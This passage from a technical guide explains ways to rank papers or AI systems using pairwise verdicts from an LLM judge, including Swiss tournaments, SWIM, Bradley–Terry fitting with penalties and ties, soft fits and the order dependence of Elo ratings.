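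o3 beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Those verdicts showed that o3 was strong but did not help rank the other 21 models. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, because nearly every model beats it.

Even with a good baseline, telling two similar systems apart takes many prompts. Suppose one system does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the baseline differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting this edge reliably takes 617 such prompts. That means about 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative baseline they found and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. They recommend a mid-ranked baseline for leaderboards and advise against using a baseline to compare three or fewer systems. If the judge has circular preferences, changing the baseline can also change the order of the other systems.

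Comparing each paper with a fixed baseline is a poor way to rank papers, because one verdict per paper would only divide them into those that beat the baseline and those that lost to it. A fixed baseline makes more sense when the question is whether something beats that particular baseline, such as whether a new version of a product beats the current one.

### Knockouts and sorting

In a knockout, the loser of each match leaves the tournament. Finding a winner among n items takes n−1 comparisons, the same number as a fixed baseline, and no comparison-only scheme can do it with fewer. A knockout suits a user who needs only one answer out of many.

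A knockout tournament ranks the items below the winner poorly. Half of the items lose in the first round, and the results don't show how they rank against each other. In a large random draw, the second-best item has almost an even chance of landing in the same half as the best. If it does, it will be eliminated before the final even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Mistakes also accumulate over the rounds. If the best item beats any opponent 80% of the time, its chance of winning a three-round knockout is 0.8³, or 51%. A knockout over the ICLR pool would need 13 rounds, and the chance would fall to about 5%. Repeating each match helps only if the errors vary between runs.

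Sorting algorithms produce a complete order. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) describes using heapsort, which arranges the items in a tree where each beats those directly below it. The algorithm removes the top item, repairs the tree with further comparisons, and repeats until the tree is empty. An efficient sort takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or roughly 92,000 for the ICLR pool, although heapsort can need up to twice as many.

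Standard sorting algorithms treat every verdict as final. For example, one algorithm inserts each new paper into a sorted list by binary search, comparing it with the middle paper, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If the judge gets the first comparison wrong, the paper ends up in the wrong half regardless of later verdicts. Sorting also produces only an order, with no measure of the gaps between papers.

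### Swiss tournaments

A Swiss tournament keeps every item in until the end and pairs items with similar records. Early rounds separate strong items from weak ones, so later rounds are mostly close matches. With n items and R rounds, it takes at most nR/2 comparisons.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* to rank 20 AI debaters by how often they persuaded an AI judge. They seeded the debaters using preliminary results, then paired each with the nearest one in the standings that it had not already met. They stopped after four rounds and 40 matches, where a round robin would have taken 190, and then fitted Elo-scale ratings to the win rates.

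Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used a Swiss tournament to choose among AI-generated research proposals, giving one point per win. To set the number of rounds, they ran the same procedure on 1,200 ICLR submissions and compared the average review scores of the top and bottom ten. The gap was 0.56 points after one round, 1.73 after five and 1.30 after six. They chose five rounds, but with only ten papers at each end, the difference between five and six could easily be chance.

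Georgiev and colleagues provide a more detailed test. Their benchmark has 1,000 mathematical problems that serve as search queries, each with 150 candidate problems. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, reads two candidates with their solutions and picks the one more relevant to the query. For each query, the tournament runs as follows:

1. In the first round, pair the 150 candidates at random. This gives 75 comparisons, and each winner gets one point.
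2. Before each later round, shuffle the candidates and sort them by points, so that tied candidates appear in random order.
3. Starting with the lowest-scoring candidate, pair each one with the unpaired candidate closest to it in points, excluding any it has already met.
4. After 20 rounds, fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts and rescale the strengths to run from 0 to 5.

A candidate that has already been compared with every other candidate still available sits out the round. Each query therefore needs at most 20 × 75 = 1,500 comparisons, instead of the 11,175 in a round robin. Over all 1,000 queries, that saves more than 9.6 million comparisons.

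To check how many rounds were enough, the team also ran the full round robin and counted the pairs of candidates that the two rankings ordered differently. After 20 rounds, about 700 of the 11,175 pairs (6%) were reversed, and further rounds brought little improvement. Both rankings came from the same judge, so this count measures only the error from comparing fewer pairs.

Two of the researchers also judged 200 examples themselves. The Swiss ranking agreed with them 78.0% of the time, the round robin 79.0%, and a tournament of random pairs with the same number of rounds 75.6%. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that Swiss pairing picks better comparisons than random pairing. The difference is in that direction, but it amounts to about five examples out of 200. The information formula also predicts a small gain when the candidates are not very far apart.

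A round robin needs (n−1)/R times as many comparisons, so the saving grows with the pool. For the 150 candidates, it would have needed about 7.5 times as many. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models on their competence as therapists, used four rounds and reports about double the efficiency of a round robin, with very similar rankings. Twenty rounds on the ICLR pool would take 71,580 comparisons, or about 20 hours at one a second, and a round robin would take 358 times as many. But each round has to wait for the one before it, whereas random pairs can all be compared at once.

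Twenty rounds is far more than the eight that the usual rule of thumb, log₂ n rounded up, gives for 150 candidates. Eight rounds are enough to leave a single undefeated item, but scoring every item from noisy verdicts takes more. Twenty evenly matched comparisons give a strength with a standard error of about 0.45, while eight give 0.71. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) scored 232 ICLR papers from their win–loss records in an eight-round tournament, and the resulting ranking barely tracked the reviewers' ratings.

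### Why win counts mislead after a Swiss tournament

Counting wins is enough to rank items in a round robin, but not in a Swiss tournament, which pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. Strong items soon face opponents they beat only about half the time, while weak items get easier opponents, so win counts understate the distance between the top and the bottom.

Win counts can also hide differences between items with the same record. Suppose two papers each win 12 of their 20 comparisons. Paper X wins early and then meets strong opponents, so its opponents have an average strength of 1.0. Paper Y loses early and recovers against weaker opponents, whose average strength is 0.2. If each opponent had the average strength, a paper's fitted strength would be that average plus the log-odds of its record, ln(12/8) = 0.41. This gives 1.41 for X and 0.61 for Y, so the model gives X a 69%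 chance of beating Y.

Ties are common when there are few rounds. In the five-round check by Si and colleagues, a paper could finish with only six scores, from 0 to 5. If undefeated papers always met each other, about 37 of the 1,200 would have finished with five wins, and scores alone can't identify the best ten of those. A rating model can separate them by the strength of the opponents they beat, although five verdicts per paper still leave a lot of uncertainty.

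Random pairing causes a milder version of the problem, which is why *OpenDeepThink* fits the Bradley–Terry model instead of using raw win rates. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment by Liusie, Raina, Fathullah and Gales in which the two methods performed almost identically when every pair was available, but the Bradley–Terry model had a small but consistent advantage on a subset of pairs. Fitting the model takes almost no compute compared with the judging, so there is little reason to rely on win counts after a Swiss tournament.

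### Adding a new system in a few matches

A leaderboard that already ranks M systems needs M more matches to include a newcomer in a full round robin. Xu and colleagues designed Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, to place it in about log₂ M. The idea resembles binary search, but the algorithm uses fitted strengths to choose each opponent. To add a system P to the ranked systems:

1. Set the number of matches to log₂ M, rounded up, with a minimum of one.
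2. Pick a random ranked system as the first opponent. The judge compares its answers with P's on every prompt.
3. Refit the Bradley–Terry model to all results so far, including the new match.
4. Choose the system whose strength is now closest to P's among those that P has not met, run that match, and refit.
5. Repeat step 4 until P has played all its matches, then add P to the ranking.

Placing a newcomer on a board of 20 systems would take five matches instead of 20. The same procedure can build a leaderboard from scratch by starting with one system and adding the others in random order. For 20 systems this takes 65 matches, about a third of the 190 in a round robin. Because the model refits every strength after each match, later results can correct an early misplacement, which ordinary binary search doesn't allow.

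Xu and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, drawing 2,000 random pools at each pool size. SWIM and a round robin matched the human ranking almost equally well, and both consistently did better than AlpacaEval's fixed baseline.

SWIM works because each match between systems provides a lot of data. An even match over 805 prompts provides about 201 units of information, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.07. If the organisers used SWIM to place a new paper among 20 others, each match would provide only one verdict. A new paper would therefore need many more opponents than a new system does, since five even verdicts give a standard error of 0.89 and the paper could land almost anywhere near the middle of the list.

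### Pairing by uncertainty

Swiss tournaments use the number of wins as a rough guide to strength. A more direct approach is to fit the model as results arrive and choose the pair with the highest p(1 − p), meaning the pair with the closest estimated strengths. But early estimates are based on only a few verdicts. An item that wins a few comparisons by luck will meet strong opponents next, and the scheme is less likely to collect results that would contradict the item's early record. This can inflate the usual estimate of reliability.

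Verhavert and colleagues avoid this by comparing new items with a reference set whose strengths are already known and stay fixed. In their studies, the set contained 140 or 200 pieces of student work. A judge first compares a new piece with a random reference item from the middle of the scale. The algorithm estimates the new piece's strength from the result, calculates p(1 − p) against every reference item, and picks the item with the highest value as the next opponent. It repeats this until the estimate is precise enough or the piece reaches a maximum number of comparisons. A lucky win can still temporarily misplace the new piece, but it can't shift the scale. They found that the method needed fewer comparisons than random pairing with near-equal counts, without losing accuracy.

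Organisers who need only a shortlist can save more comparisons by concentrating on papers near the cut. After an initial set of comparisons, some papers will be clearly above 716th place and many clearly below it. Comparing those papers further would refine the ranking without changing the shortlist. If the standard error is 0.45, papers within about 0.9 (two standard errors) of the cut are still in doubt and need more comparisons.

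The choice of pairs can also affect what the scores mean. If preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, no set of strengths fits every pair, and the pairs compared most often have the most influence on the fitted strengths. For platforms that rank models by human preferences, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) defines the correct scores as those that fit best when every pair of models has equal weight, and adjusts the estimate for how the platform chose its pairs. Without such a correction, two adaptive tournaments using the same judge could produce different scores for the same pool, even with unlimited data.

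### Costs and uses of each scheme

The costs below count each pair once, in one order. For systems, multiply by the number of prompts.

| Scheme | Comparisons for n items | For 150 items | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | n(n−1)/2 | 11,175 | Small pools of systems | Cost grows with the square of the pool |
| Random pairs, k per item | nk/2 | 1,500 with k = 20 | Large pools, with all comparisons run at once | Many lopsided pairs if strengths vary widely |
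| Fixed baseline | n−1 | 149 | Testing systems against a reference product | A very strong or weak baseline separates the others poorly |
| Knockout | n−1 | 149 | Finding one winner | One wrong verdict can eliminate the best item |
| Sorting | About n log₂ n | About 1,100 | A complete order from a very consistent judge | Early errors persist, and gaps remain unknown |
| Swiss, R rounds | At most nR/2 | 1,500 with R = 20 | Scoring a large pool | Win counts mislead without a rating model |
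| SWIM | About log₂ n per new system | 8 | Adding a system to a leaderboard | Too few verdicts to place a single item |
| Pairing by uncertainty | Depends on the stopping rule | Varies | Placing new items on a fixed scale, or settling a cut | Early luck steers later pairs unless reference strengths are fixed |

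## Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

After the tournament, the organisers have a mostly empty table of wins. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the paper strengths that best explain the recorded results. The arithmetic is simple and takes little computation. The scores depend more on how the organisers treat papers that never lose, how they count ties, and whether they use the judge's probabilities or only its verdicts.

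### The likelihood

The formulas are shorter on a ratio scale. Let π = exp(θ), so that a paper with twice another's π is a two-to-one favourite to beat it. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj)

Any set of strengths gives a probability to every verdict in the table. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of results under the model. Maximum likelihood picks the strengths that make it as large as possible. Software usually works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

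ln L = Σ wij ln(πi / (πi + πj))

In this formula, wij is the number of times i beat j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. For the earlier table of 45 verdicts on papers A, B and C, equal strengths give every verdict a probability of one half, so ln L is −31.2. Strengths in the ratio 4:2:1 raise ln L to −26.6, the highest value any ratio can reach, and make the observed table about 98 times as probable as equal strengths do.

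At the maximum, each paper's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

Wi = Σ nij πi / (πi + πj)

Wi is paper i's total wins and nij is the number of times it met opponent j. A paper's strength therefore depends on how many comparisons it won and which opponents it faced, but not on which of them it beat. If two papers face the same opponents and each wins half its comparisons, they get the same strength, even if one beat the strong opponents and the other beat the weak ones. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, note that Bradley–Terry is the only model of this kind in which win totals contain all the information about strength.

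### The iterative update

The equation has πi on both sides and generally has no direct solution, but rearranging it gives a rule that improves any initial guess:

new πi = Wi / Σ [nij / (πi + πj)]

Zermelo published this method with his chess model. It works as follows:

1. Give every paper a strength of 1.
2. For each paper, divide the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two strengths, and add up the results.
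3. Divide the paper's wins by that total to get its new strength.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the strengths stop changing, rescaling them if convenient, since only their ratios matter.

Paper A has 15 comparisons with B and 15 with C, so its total on the first pass is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15. Its new strength is 22/15 = 1.467. The same calculation gives 15/15 = 1.000 for B and 8/15 = 0.533 for C. On the second pass, A's total is 15/2.467 + 15/2.000 = 13.58, and its strength rises to 22/13.58 = 1.620.

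| Pass | A : B : C | A's lead over C in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 | 176 |
| 2 | 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 | 218 |
| 3 | 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 | 230 |
| 7 | 3.99 : 2.00 : 1 | 240 |
| Limit | 4 : 2 : 1 | 241 |

The final scores are 241 Elo points for A and 120 for B, with C set to 0. They predict that A beats B in 4/6 = 67% of comparisons, A beats C in 4/5 = 80%, and B beats C in 2/3 = 67%. These predictions exactly match the observed rates of 10/15, 12/15 and 10/15.

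Real tables rarely fit the model this well. If A had beaten C only 9 times out of 15, no set of scores would match all the observed win rates. The model would predict a 59% win rate for A over B, where the judge gave 67%, and 68% for A over C, where the judge gave 60%. Comparing predicted and observed win rates is a simple way to check how well a single scale describes the judge's preferences.

### Algorithms for larger pools

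Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* why the update never lowers the likelihood. Each pass maximizes a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and never exceeds it elsewhere, so any increase in the simpler function increases the log-likelihood by at least as much. If a finite solution exists, the passes converge to it from any starting point.

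They can converge slowly, however. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation into a different update:

new πi = Σ [wij πj / (πi + πj)] / Σ [wji / (πi + πj)]

The top sum covers the paper's wins and the bottom sum its losses. In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's update took an average of 1,270 passes to reach a strict accuracy target, and Newman's took 12. On a set of 9,097 photographs with 247,531 comparisons, about the scale of the ICLR pool, Zermelo's update took 911 passes and Newman's took 22. On the three-paper table, with papers updated one at a time, Newman's update brings A's lead within a point of its final value in three passes, while Zermelo's takes seven. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also favours Newman's update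 for speed.

Newton's method, a standard alternative that uses the curvature of the likelihood, needs few passes, but each takes a lot of work, which grows with the cube of the number of items. Hunter compared the two approaches on an extension of the model to races, using results for 83 drivers. The simple update took 26 passes and about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton's method performed badly on its own, and a version with safeguards took 14.45 million operations.

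For the conference, any of these takes far less computation than the judging. Stopping too soon is the more practical risk. The passes in the table start from equal strengths and spread the papers apart, so an early stop leaves the scores too close together. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) used Zermelo's update to rank research proposals competing for time at a neutron source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared every pair of proposals in each application round. The team ran the update until no score changed by more than one part in 100 million, with a limit of 10,000 passes.

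### Fitting the model as a logistic regression

Organisers don't need special software. The model says that the log-odds of a win equal θi − θj, which is a logistic regression with one column per paper. In each row, the first paper has +1, the second has −1, and every other paper has 0. The running example needs only three rows:

| A | B | C | Wins for the first paper | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
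| +1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 12 | 3 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 10 | 5 |

The regression has no constant term and leaves out one paper's column, which fixes that paper's θ at zero. Leaving out C gives coefficients of 1.39 (ln 4) for A and 0.69 (ln 2) for B. Multiplying by 173.7 gives the same Elo scores as before. Hunter notes that if the organisers include a constant, it measures the advantage of being listed first, which makes it useful for correcting position bias.

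*Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes a package that builds these columns automatically and passes them to standard regression software. The package can also express strength as a function of known features of the items. For the ICLR pool, 100,000 comparisons make a table with 100,000 rows and 7,157 columns, with at most two nonzero entries in each row. The organisers should store it in a sparse format, which keeps only those entries. They should also check their software's default settings, because some machine-learning libraries penalise large coefficients unless the user turns the penalty off.

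### When no finite answer exists

If a paper wins every comparison, maximum likelihood gives it an infinite strength. Suppose it beats one opponent 15 times out of 15. A lead of 400 Elo points gives that record a probability of 24%, 800 points gives 86%, and 1,200 points gives 98.5%. A larger lead always fits better, so no finite lead fits best. A paper that loses every comparison gets a strength of minus infinity for the same reason.

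Groups of papers can cause the same problem even if every paper has both wins and losses. If the judge never compares vision papers with theory papers, the gap between the two fields' scores is arbitrary, as it is for a reward model trained only on pairs within fields. If the vision papers win every comparison with theory papers, doubling π for all the vision papers always improves the fit.

Hunter gives the exact condition, which comes from the mathematician Lester Ford. For every way of splitting the pool into two groups, each group must contain a paper that has beaten a paper in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every paper to every other. Standard network-analysis software can check this before the fit.

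The condition often fails when each paper has few comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed a study in which examiners compared random pairs from 150 school essays, with about 13 comparisons per essay. Eight essays had won or lost every comparison. In the five-round Swiss tournament described earlier, about 37 of the 1,200 papers would finish unbeaten, and their estimated strengths would be infinite.

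The output may not make the problem obvious. Zermelo's update raises an unbeaten paper's strength on every pass but never reaches infinity, so the program reports a large number that depends on when it stopped. Newman's update reaches infinity on the first pass because the sum in its denominator is zero.

One remedy is to drop the items that cause the problem. Hunter removed four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered, and Newman removed three animals from data on dominance among vervet monkeys. Conference organisers can't drop unbeaten papers, since those may be the best in the pool.

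### Penalties and priors

The usual fix is to add a mild assumption that extreme strengths are unlikely. Newman assumes that a paper's chance of beating an average paper is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. This prior has the same effect as giving each paper one invented win and one invented loss against an average paper, so a chain of wins through the average paper connects every paper to every other.

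The drawback is shrinkage, which pulls all scores towards the middle. The table shows how large the shrinkage is for papers whose opponents were all of average strength.

| Record | Elo points without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wins in 5 | 241 | 159 |
| 15 wins in 20 | 191 | 170 |
| 5 wins in 5 | Infinite | 311 |
| 20 wins in 20 | Infinite | 529 |

The prior shrinks scores most for papers with few comparisons, so it can change the ranking. A paper that won 4 of 5 comparisons ranks above one that won 15 of 20 without the prior, but below it with the prior. This is often reasonable, because fewer comparisons are weaker evidence. Comparing every paper about equally often keeps the ranking from depending on the strength of the prior. In the running example, where each paper has 30 comparisons, the prior only reduces A's lead over C from 241 to about 228 points.

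For an unbeaten paper, the penalty largely determines the score. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared θ values from the log-likelihood. Under that weaker penalty, a paper with 20 wins in 20 against average opponents would score about 911 points instead of 529. The organisers can conclude only that the paper is well ahead, and shouldn't read much into the exact figure. Kargi and Salinas were scoring chatbots with roughly 900 appearances each, so their penalty would have had little effect on most scores.

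A very weak penalty can also slow the fitting. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets weaker. One of Newman's tests used data on 15 wolves with more than 10,000 interactions. The prior, worth two comparisons per wolf, was weak relative to that much data, and adding it raised the number of passes for Zermelo's update from 2,410 to 49,200.

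### Penalties after adaptive pairing

Adaptive pairing makes the choice of penalty more important. When two strong papers meet, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent pushes its estimate up. Similarly, when two weak papers meet, losing to a weak opponent pushes the loser's estimate down. With only a few comparisons per paper, later results may not correct these shifts. Hamilton and Tawn point out that the same table of results gives the same strengths however the organisers chose the pairs. But adaptive pairing more often produces tables that exaggerate the gaps between papers.

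They tested four penalties in simulated tournaments with 100 items, 20 rounds and either random or Swiss pairing:

- The ε-adjustment, the most common in educational work, moves every win total slightly towards half of the item's comparisons.
- The dummy item adds a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss against an average item, like a weaker form of Newman's prior.
- Firth's method adjusts the likelihood to remove the largest part of the bias that small samples cause.
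- The α-adjustment adds a tiny, equal number of wins in each direction to every pair in the pool.

All four worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairing, all four stretched the scale to some extent, and only the α-adjustment kept the overall spread of scores close to the true one. Hamilton and Tawn give a plausible reason. Two items that meet in a Swiss tournament are probably close in strength, but the ordinary likelihood doesn't use that fact. The α-adjustment roughly compensates by penalising large gaps between pairs.

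The essay data show how large the effect can be. Examiners judged the same 150 essays once with adaptive pairing and once with random pairing, and the combined data also included a small round robin. The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted strengths, in log-odds.

| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | No finite fit | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
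| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item, 0.25 wins and losses | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The true spread, estimated from the combined data with about 31 comparisons per essay, was roughly 1.2 to 1.5. Fitting the adaptive tournament's data without a penalty gave a spread about three times as large. With the common ε-adjustment, the spread was still 3.76. The α-adjustment came closest, but it needed α = 0.5 to reach the right range, and that setting shrank the scores from random pairs too much. No single setting was best for both kinds of tournament.

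Hamilton and Tawn also propose correcting the bias by simulation, which removed most of it in their tests. The simulation requires the exact pairing rule, and they couldn't apply it to the essays because details of the rule had been lost. Organisers who pair adaptively should therefore keep the code that chose the pairs. They should also be more cautious about the gaps between scores than about their order. An Elo lead of 400 points from a lightly penalised Swiss tournament may correspond to much less than ten-to-one odds.

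### Ties

A judge may be allowed to call a tie, or the organisers may record one when the verdict changes after they swap the order of the papers. The simplest treatment gives each paper half a win, as Ding and colleagues did for proposals their judge called equal. Kargi and Salinas follow the Chatbot Arena convention of entering a tie as two rows, one for each possible winner, each with half the normal weight. Any method of fitting the model works with half-wins, which also help to avoid infinite strengths because a tie counts as a partial win in both directions.

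Counting a tie as half a win for each side makes ten ties equivalent to five wins and five losses. The model has no separate probability for a tie, so it can't predict how often one will occur. Two extensions add a parameter for ties.

In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge estimates the gap between two papers with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is below a threshold. With a threshold of ln κ, the chance that i wins outright is πi/(πi + κπj), and the chance that j wins is πj/(πj + κπi). The remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

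In the Davidson model, a win for i, a win for j and a tie have probabilities in the ratio πi : πj : ν√(πiπj). The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Both models make ties most likely between equal papers, but their tie probabilities differ as the gap between papers grows. In the table, κ = 2 and ν = 1, so equal papers tie a third of the time in both models.

| Strength ratio | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss |
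|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 4 to 1 | 57% / 29% / 14% | 67% / 22% / 11% |
| 16 to 1 | 76% / 19% / 5% | 89% / 8% / 3% |

The treatment of ties changes what a rating gap means, so two leaderboards could show different leads from the same votes. Under the Davidson model, a strength ratio of 4 means four-to-one odds among comparisons with a winner, which corresponds to 241 Elo points. Counting the same ties as half-wins gives a win share of 71%, or odds of only 2.5 to 1, which corresponds to 159 points.

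Half-wins are adequate if the organisers want only a ranking and ties are rare. If ties are common and the gaps between scores matter, the Davidson model keeps the usual meaning of the Elo scale. It needs its own fitting routine because ordinary logistic regression can't fit it. Newman's method fits it quickly, averaging 27 passes on simulated data, compared with 1,130 for Davidson's original algorithm.

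Organisers could also stop the judge from declaring ties. Xu and colleagues tested this with three chatbots of similar quality on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned in writing and had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the answers left its preferences on all three pairs unchanged for 301 prompts. When it could also declare a tie, the number fell to 210.

### Probabilities in place of verdicts

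Many language models can return a probability along with a verdict. A soft fit adds up these probabilities instead of counting whole wins. If the judge gives A a 70% chance of being the better paper, A gets 0.7 of a win and B gets 0.3. The likelihood and the update keep the same form, but wij can now be a fraction. In a regression that accepts only wins and losses, the organisers can enter the comparison twice, once as a win for A with weight 0.7 and once as a loss for A with weight 0.3.

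The calculation behind a soft fit predates AI judges. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* describes a 1998 method by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani that uses it to combine pairwise probabilities and estimate which of several classes an item belongs to. The method chooses strengths whose predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the given ones, using a standard measure of distance between distributions.

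Soft fits can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In the running example, 15 sampled verdicts per pair gave win rates of 67%, 80% and 67%. If the judge reported those probabilities directly, one comparison per pair would give the same 4:2:1 ratio. Soft fits also help when a judge always returns the same verdict for a given pair. Repeating the comparisons would produce only 15–0 results, and the fit would have no finite solution, but the judge's probabilities may still show that some pairs are close.

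There is little evidence that soft fits improve rankings. Xu and colleagues fitted the model to their round robin of 20 chatbots in three ways and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's. One of the fits used rounded probabilities, counting those from 47.5% to 52.5% as ties.

| Fit | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Rounded | 84.8% | 67.4% |
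| Hard | 84.4% | 66.3% |

Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs two rankings order differently. With 20 chatbots there are 190 pairs, so these figures mean that the soft fit disagrees with the human ranking on 30 pairs, the rounded fit on 31 and the hard fit on 32. A difference of two pairs, with one judge and one set of chatbots, is too small to establish that soft fits rank better.

There is stronger evidence that they improve the gaps between ratings, provided the probabilities are realistic. Kargi and Salinas had eight AI judges score pairs of chatbot answers on six criteria. A hard fit counts any lead in the average score as a full win, even though the judges agreed with human voters only 53% of the time when the scores were closest, compared with 85% when they differed by more than 4 points. As a result, the hard fit rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low.

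The soft fit converts each score difference s into a probability σ(βs), with β chosen to match human votes on other chatbots. With β = 0.5, a lead of 1 point becomes a 62% preference and a lead of 4 points becomes 88%. Across 55 chatbots, the average error against ratings based on human votes fell from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9. The order hardly changed, and each judge's rank correlation moved by 0.012 or less. Organisers who only want a shortlist would gain little from this step, but it matters if they plan to interpret the size of the gaps between ratings. Setting β requires some human comparisons.

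Fitting the model to a judge's raw probabilities (a soft fit) can give a worse ranking than fitting it only to which option the judge preferred (a hard fit). Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compared the two for eight small open-weight models that judged article summaries. Hard fits agreed better with human ratings for six of the eight, by up to 2.9 points of rank correlation. The two methods give the same order if a judge's probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the probabilities conflict with one another, a soft fit has to reconcile both their directions and their sizes, while a hard fit uses only the directions. When Qian and colleagues pooled the probabilities of all eight judges, some of the inconsistency averaged out, and the soft fit did better, at 49.4 against 47.3.

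A soft fit from few comparisons also needs a weaker penalty. Newman's prior adds two invented comparisons per paper, a small number compared with 30 real ones. But with one soft comparison per pair, each paper in the running example has only two real comparisons, and the same prior cuts A's lead over C from 241 points to 133.

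## Elo updates, win rates and other rating rules

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model uses all the verdicts at once. Many AI leaderboards use simpler rules, such as Elo, which adjusts two ratings after each comparison, or counting wins. With a fixed pool such as the conference papers, counting wins often gives nearly the same order as Bradley–Terry, while the Elo update can introduce errors.

### The Elo update

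After each comparison, the Elo update moves an item's rating R by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

new R = R + K(S − E)

S is the result: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. E is the expected result, which comes from the Bradley–Terry formula on the Elo scale:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's R − R)/400))

The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The step size K sets the largest possible change. With K = 32, beating an equally rated item earns 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points lower earns 3.

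Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose two papers start at 1500 with K = 32, and each beats the other once. After the first comparison, the winner has 1516 and the loser has 1484. The second result is an upset, so the ratings move by about 17.5 points instead of 16. The paper that won first ends at about 1498.5 and the other at about 1501.5. Bradley–Terry gives them equal strengths, since each won once.

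The three-point gap is small, but the effect builds up over many comparisons because each new result reduces the influence of earlier ones. The table gives approximate figures for an item whose opponents have stable ratings close to its true strength.

| K | Distance covered from starting rating to true rating after 28 comparisons | Comparisons until a verdict's influence halves | Standard deviation of the rating after many comparisons |
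|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 120 | 19 points |
| 16 | 48% | 30 | 38 points |
| 32 | 73% | 15 | 53 points |

No value of K suits the conference pool. With 28 comparisons per paper, a small K leaves most papers close to their starting rating, and a large K gives the last few verdicts too much weight. More data doesn't fix this overweighting. An Arena model with about 72,000 votes has a Bradley–Terry margin of error of roughly 4 points, but its rating would fluctuate by much more than that in a single pass of Elo updates, even with K = 4.

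Giving old results less weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. But a paper's text doesn't change during the tournament, so the first verdict on it is as informative as the last.

### Averaging over many orders

A common remedy for Elo's dependence on comparison order is to shuffle the comparisons, rerun the updates and average the final ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,000 simulated comparisons between two models. When the better model won 60% of the time, one order was usually enough to rank the two correctly. When it won 51% or 55%, the ratings often crossed, and they became stable only after averaging over about 100 orders.

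They recommend at least 100 orders, and a smaller K when models are closely matched. But K can also be too small. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1 and 100 orders, B finished 20 points above A. With K = 16, A finished 7 points ahead, as it should. B gained points from beating C, and with the smaller K, A's rating probably rose too slowly to catch up.

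Averaging removes the effect of order, but the starting rating still affects the result. Suppose two papers start with the same rating and one wins three of their four comparisons. With K = 32, the average gap over all possible orders is 56 points, while the Bradley–Terry gap is 191. Giving every paper the same starting rating therefore acts like a strong prior, but its strength depends on K and the number of comparisons.

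Current leaderboards handle order dependence differently. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which scores automated research systems, uses K = 32 and averages over 4,000 orders. *HumorRank* (2026) averages over only 10 orders, but uses Bradley–Terry for its main scores and Elo as a check. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between chatbots, reports both methods, with K = 4 for Elo. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplements its Elo ratings with Bradley–Terry because of order dependence.

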